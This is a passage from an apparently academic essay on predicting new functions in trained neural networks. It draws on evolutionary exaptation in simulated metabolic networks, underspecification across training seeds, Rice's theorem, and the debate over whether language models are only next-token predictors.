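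Experiments with learning systems make this difficult to accept. *Hierarchical Affordance Discovery using Intrinsic Motivation* (2020) describes a robot that learned by exploring what it could do with the objects around it. It had to collide with an object to discover that it could push things, and it then learned that it could not push fixed red objects. In most runs, it discovered 12 such possibilities for action. The seekers in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game also learned to ride on boxes, which surprised the researchers.

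Roli and colleagues anticipate objections like these and reply that the designers of a learning system still choose the variables in its data and the measure of success. Similarly, they argue that the digital creatures in Avida, a simulation of evolution, can learn to exploit new sources of food only because the programmers made those things usable as food. By that standard, riding on boxes was not new either, since it followed from the rules of the simulation. But almost anything a program does would then count as implicit in its design after the fact, and it's hard to see what result could prove the claim wrong.

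Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's outputs depend entirely on its inputs, whereas an organism's actions arise partly from its own history. But a trained network's outputs also depend on its weights, which are a product of its history. Jaeger was still defending the distinction in July 2026 on the podcast Brain Inspired, in *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). The episode presents the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

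The supposed limits of algorithms don't make AI systems any harder to predict, whoever is right about them. Roli and colleagues say that a chess program can surprise people even though its moves are fully deducible. If so, any new use a network makes of its learned components can in principle be deduced from its weights and inputs. On this view, nobody can list what people will want from the network, which tools they will connect to it, or what they will train it to do next.

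### Regular totals in metabolism

Isolated examples such as feathers and swim bladders can't show how common reuse is. Barve and Wagner (2013), in *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, addressed this problem with the simulations of metabolism mentioned earlier. Each simulated network contained 1,397 chemical reactions from a pool of 5,906. To find out whether a network could live on a given carbon source, they looked for the reaction rates v that produce the most biomass while satisfying

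Sv = 0 and a ≤ v ≤ b.

The matrix S records how much of each substance every reaction consumes or produces, so the first condition means that no substance accumulates or runs out. The second condition keeps each reaction's rate within its limits. A network passed the test if it could make all 63 basic substances that the bacterium *E. coli* needs to grow.

Networks that had to live on glucose could live on an average of 4.86 extra carbon sources, with a standard deviation of 2.83. Barve and Wagner then repeated the procedure with each of the other 49 sources as the requirement, for a total of 25,000 networks, 500 per source. The average number of extra sources ranged from 0.1 for deoxyadenosine to 9.75 for acetate, and 18 of the 50 sources had a higher average than glucose. Increasing the sample to 5,000 networks for some sources did not change the results.

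As noted earlier, it is a safe bet that a network selected on glucose will have some extra ability, but harder to say which one. A forecaster who named a source at random would be right only about 10% of the time, because 4.86/49 is 0.099. If each source were an independent 10% chance, the standard deviation would be

√(49 × 0.099 × 0.901) ≈ 2.1.

The measured value is higher, which suggests that some of these abilities tend to occur together.

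Barve and Wagner did find such groups. For example, networks selected for a carbon source that cells process by glycolysis, the pathway that breaks down glucose, were more likely to be able to use other such sources. The number of reactions separating two sources was a less reliable predictor, and its rank correlation with the share of networks that could use both was −0.42. The earlier statement that chemical similarity to glucose was a poor guide therefore applies more to distance in reactions than to broad chemical type.

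These results don't refute Kauffman's argument, because Barve and Wagner chose the 50 carbon sources before they started. The same method could not have predicted that some metabolic enzymes would end up refracting light in the lens of the eye. The totals may also be too high for real organisms, since the simulation assumes that cells can absorb every carbon source.

Evidence from living organisms is more limited. When the results came out, Wagner told Quanta Magazine that his team was still working out how to test them in organisms. Barve and Wagner cite an experiment in which other researchers bred bacteria to grow better on xylose, a sugar. The bacteria became equally good at using arabinose, another sugar, which their ancestors could not use. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* reports that adapting *E. coli* to one carbon source made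 it easier to adapt it to another later, and concludes that a series of useful steps can explain complex innovations without appealing to by-products. The two accounts differ on where new abilities come from, but in both, an organism's existing abilities affect which ones it can gain next.

### Many networks for the same data

Underdetermination is a more direct problem for anyone forecasting from training data:

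1. Many different networks can fit the same training data equally well.
2. These networks can behave differently on other inputs.
3. Therefore, the data and objective alone don't determine how a trained network will behave on those inputs.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained sets of models that differed only in their random seeds, which determine things like the starting weights and the order of the data. The models performed about equally well on ordinary test data but differed on tests meant to resemble actual use. The bracket networks that learned different rules from the same strings are another example. Barve and Wagner's networks show the same pattern outside machine learning, since all 500 could sustain life on glucose but differed in which other carbon sources they could use.

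The conclusion holds for a forecaster who knows only the data and the objective, but forecasters can often find out more. If the hardware performs every calculation in the same order, the seed, code and data together determine the final network. But nobody can tell which network a seed will produce without running the training. Training with many seeds is more useful. If 30 of 100 networks learn a certain rule, a reasonable forecast is that the next one has a 30% chance of learning it, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. This is practical for small networks but far too expensive for the largest ones.

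Examining checkpoints during a training run narrows down which new uses may appear. For example, a previous-token head can form before copying appears. But checkpoints can also be misleading, because a network may pass through a stage that leaves no trace in its final behaviour.

The internals of a finished network determine its response to any given input, and running the network shows what that response is. Similarly, in the metabolic simulations, a list of a network's reactions is enough to work out whether it can use a given carbon source. But complete knowledge of a base model is not enough to determine what its components will do after fine-tuning, because that also depends on the new data. The outcome is therefore underdetermined again with each round of training, although the forecaster now starts from a known network.

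### What computability rules out

An argument from computer science seems to set a limit that no amount of information could remove:

1. No program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property.
2. AI systems are programs.
3. Therefore, no program can correctly predict all the behaviour of every possible AI system.

The first premise is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any property of a program's outputs that some programs have and others lack, no checking program can correctly classify every program. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program ever answers "yes". For any program P and input x, someone could write a program Q that runs P on x, discards the result and then answers "yes". Q answers "yes" only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program will finish on a given input.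 Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

The theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but not a method that works on a particular network or one that sometimes answers "don't know". A transformer performs a limited number of operations for each token, so it always finishes. If its inputs also have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a researcher could in principle test them all. A network that reads strings of exactly 20 brackets has 2²⁰ possible inputs, or about a million, which a computer can check quickly. A language model with 100,000 possible tokens and inputs 1,000 tokens long has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to test in practice, but someone who understood the network might find a proof that doesn't require testing every input.

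Estimating a probability takes far fewer tests. If a behaviour occurs on a fraction p of inputs, the probability that n random tests will all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behaviour occurs on 0.1% of inputs, the chance of not seeing it in 3,000 independent tests is about 5%. After 3,000 tests without the behaviour, a rate above 0.1% is therefore unlikely, provided that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. New uses often arise when inputs come from a different source.

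An agent that can store unlimited notes and keep working indefinitely is closer to the programs that Rice's theorem covers, because nothing guarantees that it will stop. If its developer limits it to a fixed number of steps, the developer can again answer any question about what it does in a given environment by running it for that many steps. The developer may not know the environment, but that problem is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

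Roli and colleagues mention programs whose output nobody can predict without running them in full. Training could be like this, in which case an exact forecast would take as much computation as the training itself. Approximate forecasts may still take much less. Only experiments can show whether they do, and Howe's early warning of copying is one case where a shortcut exists.

### Whether the training objective fixes a function

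Predicting a new function also requires deciding what counts as one. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare two household products in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* to argue that the training objective doesn't permanently fix a network's function. If it did, a language model could only ever be a predictor of tokens, whatever people later trained it to do.

Grzankowski and colleagues say that a thing's function changes only when people both use it differently and develop it further for the new use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children started playing with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. The makers of WD-40 designed it to displace water from machine parts, and many people now use it as a lubricant. The company seems to have left the basic product largely unchanged, so Grzankowski and colleagues say that it is still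 just a water displacer. Language models meet the condition for a change of function, because developers fine-tune them to answer questions and give advice.

Their main opponent is Murray Shanahan, who wrote of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He also says that predicting tokens is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before. So the two sides seem to disagree less about what language models can do than about how to describe it.

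Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that the narrow description explains too little. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, so token prediction can't explain why only the first is good at baseball questions. They compare the narrow description to the "gene's-eye view" of evolution, which treats genes as the only units of selection and, they say, leaves out how genes work together in a genome. Their argument is a good reason to describe a model at more than one level, but it doesn't show that the model's function has changed.

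Their condition is easy to apply to the frozen heads in Bektursun's experiment. Those heads resemble WD-40, because they served a new task without any further training of their own. The backtracking direction in Llama is harder to classify. Developers did train the model further for reasoning, but the direction itself may have changed less than the way the rest of the network responds to it. Longo and colleagues define a part's function by its role in sustaining the whole, so a part could gain a new function without changing. A forecaster can avoid disputes about the direction's function by predicting something measurable, such as how much removing it will reduce backtracking in the fine-tuned model.
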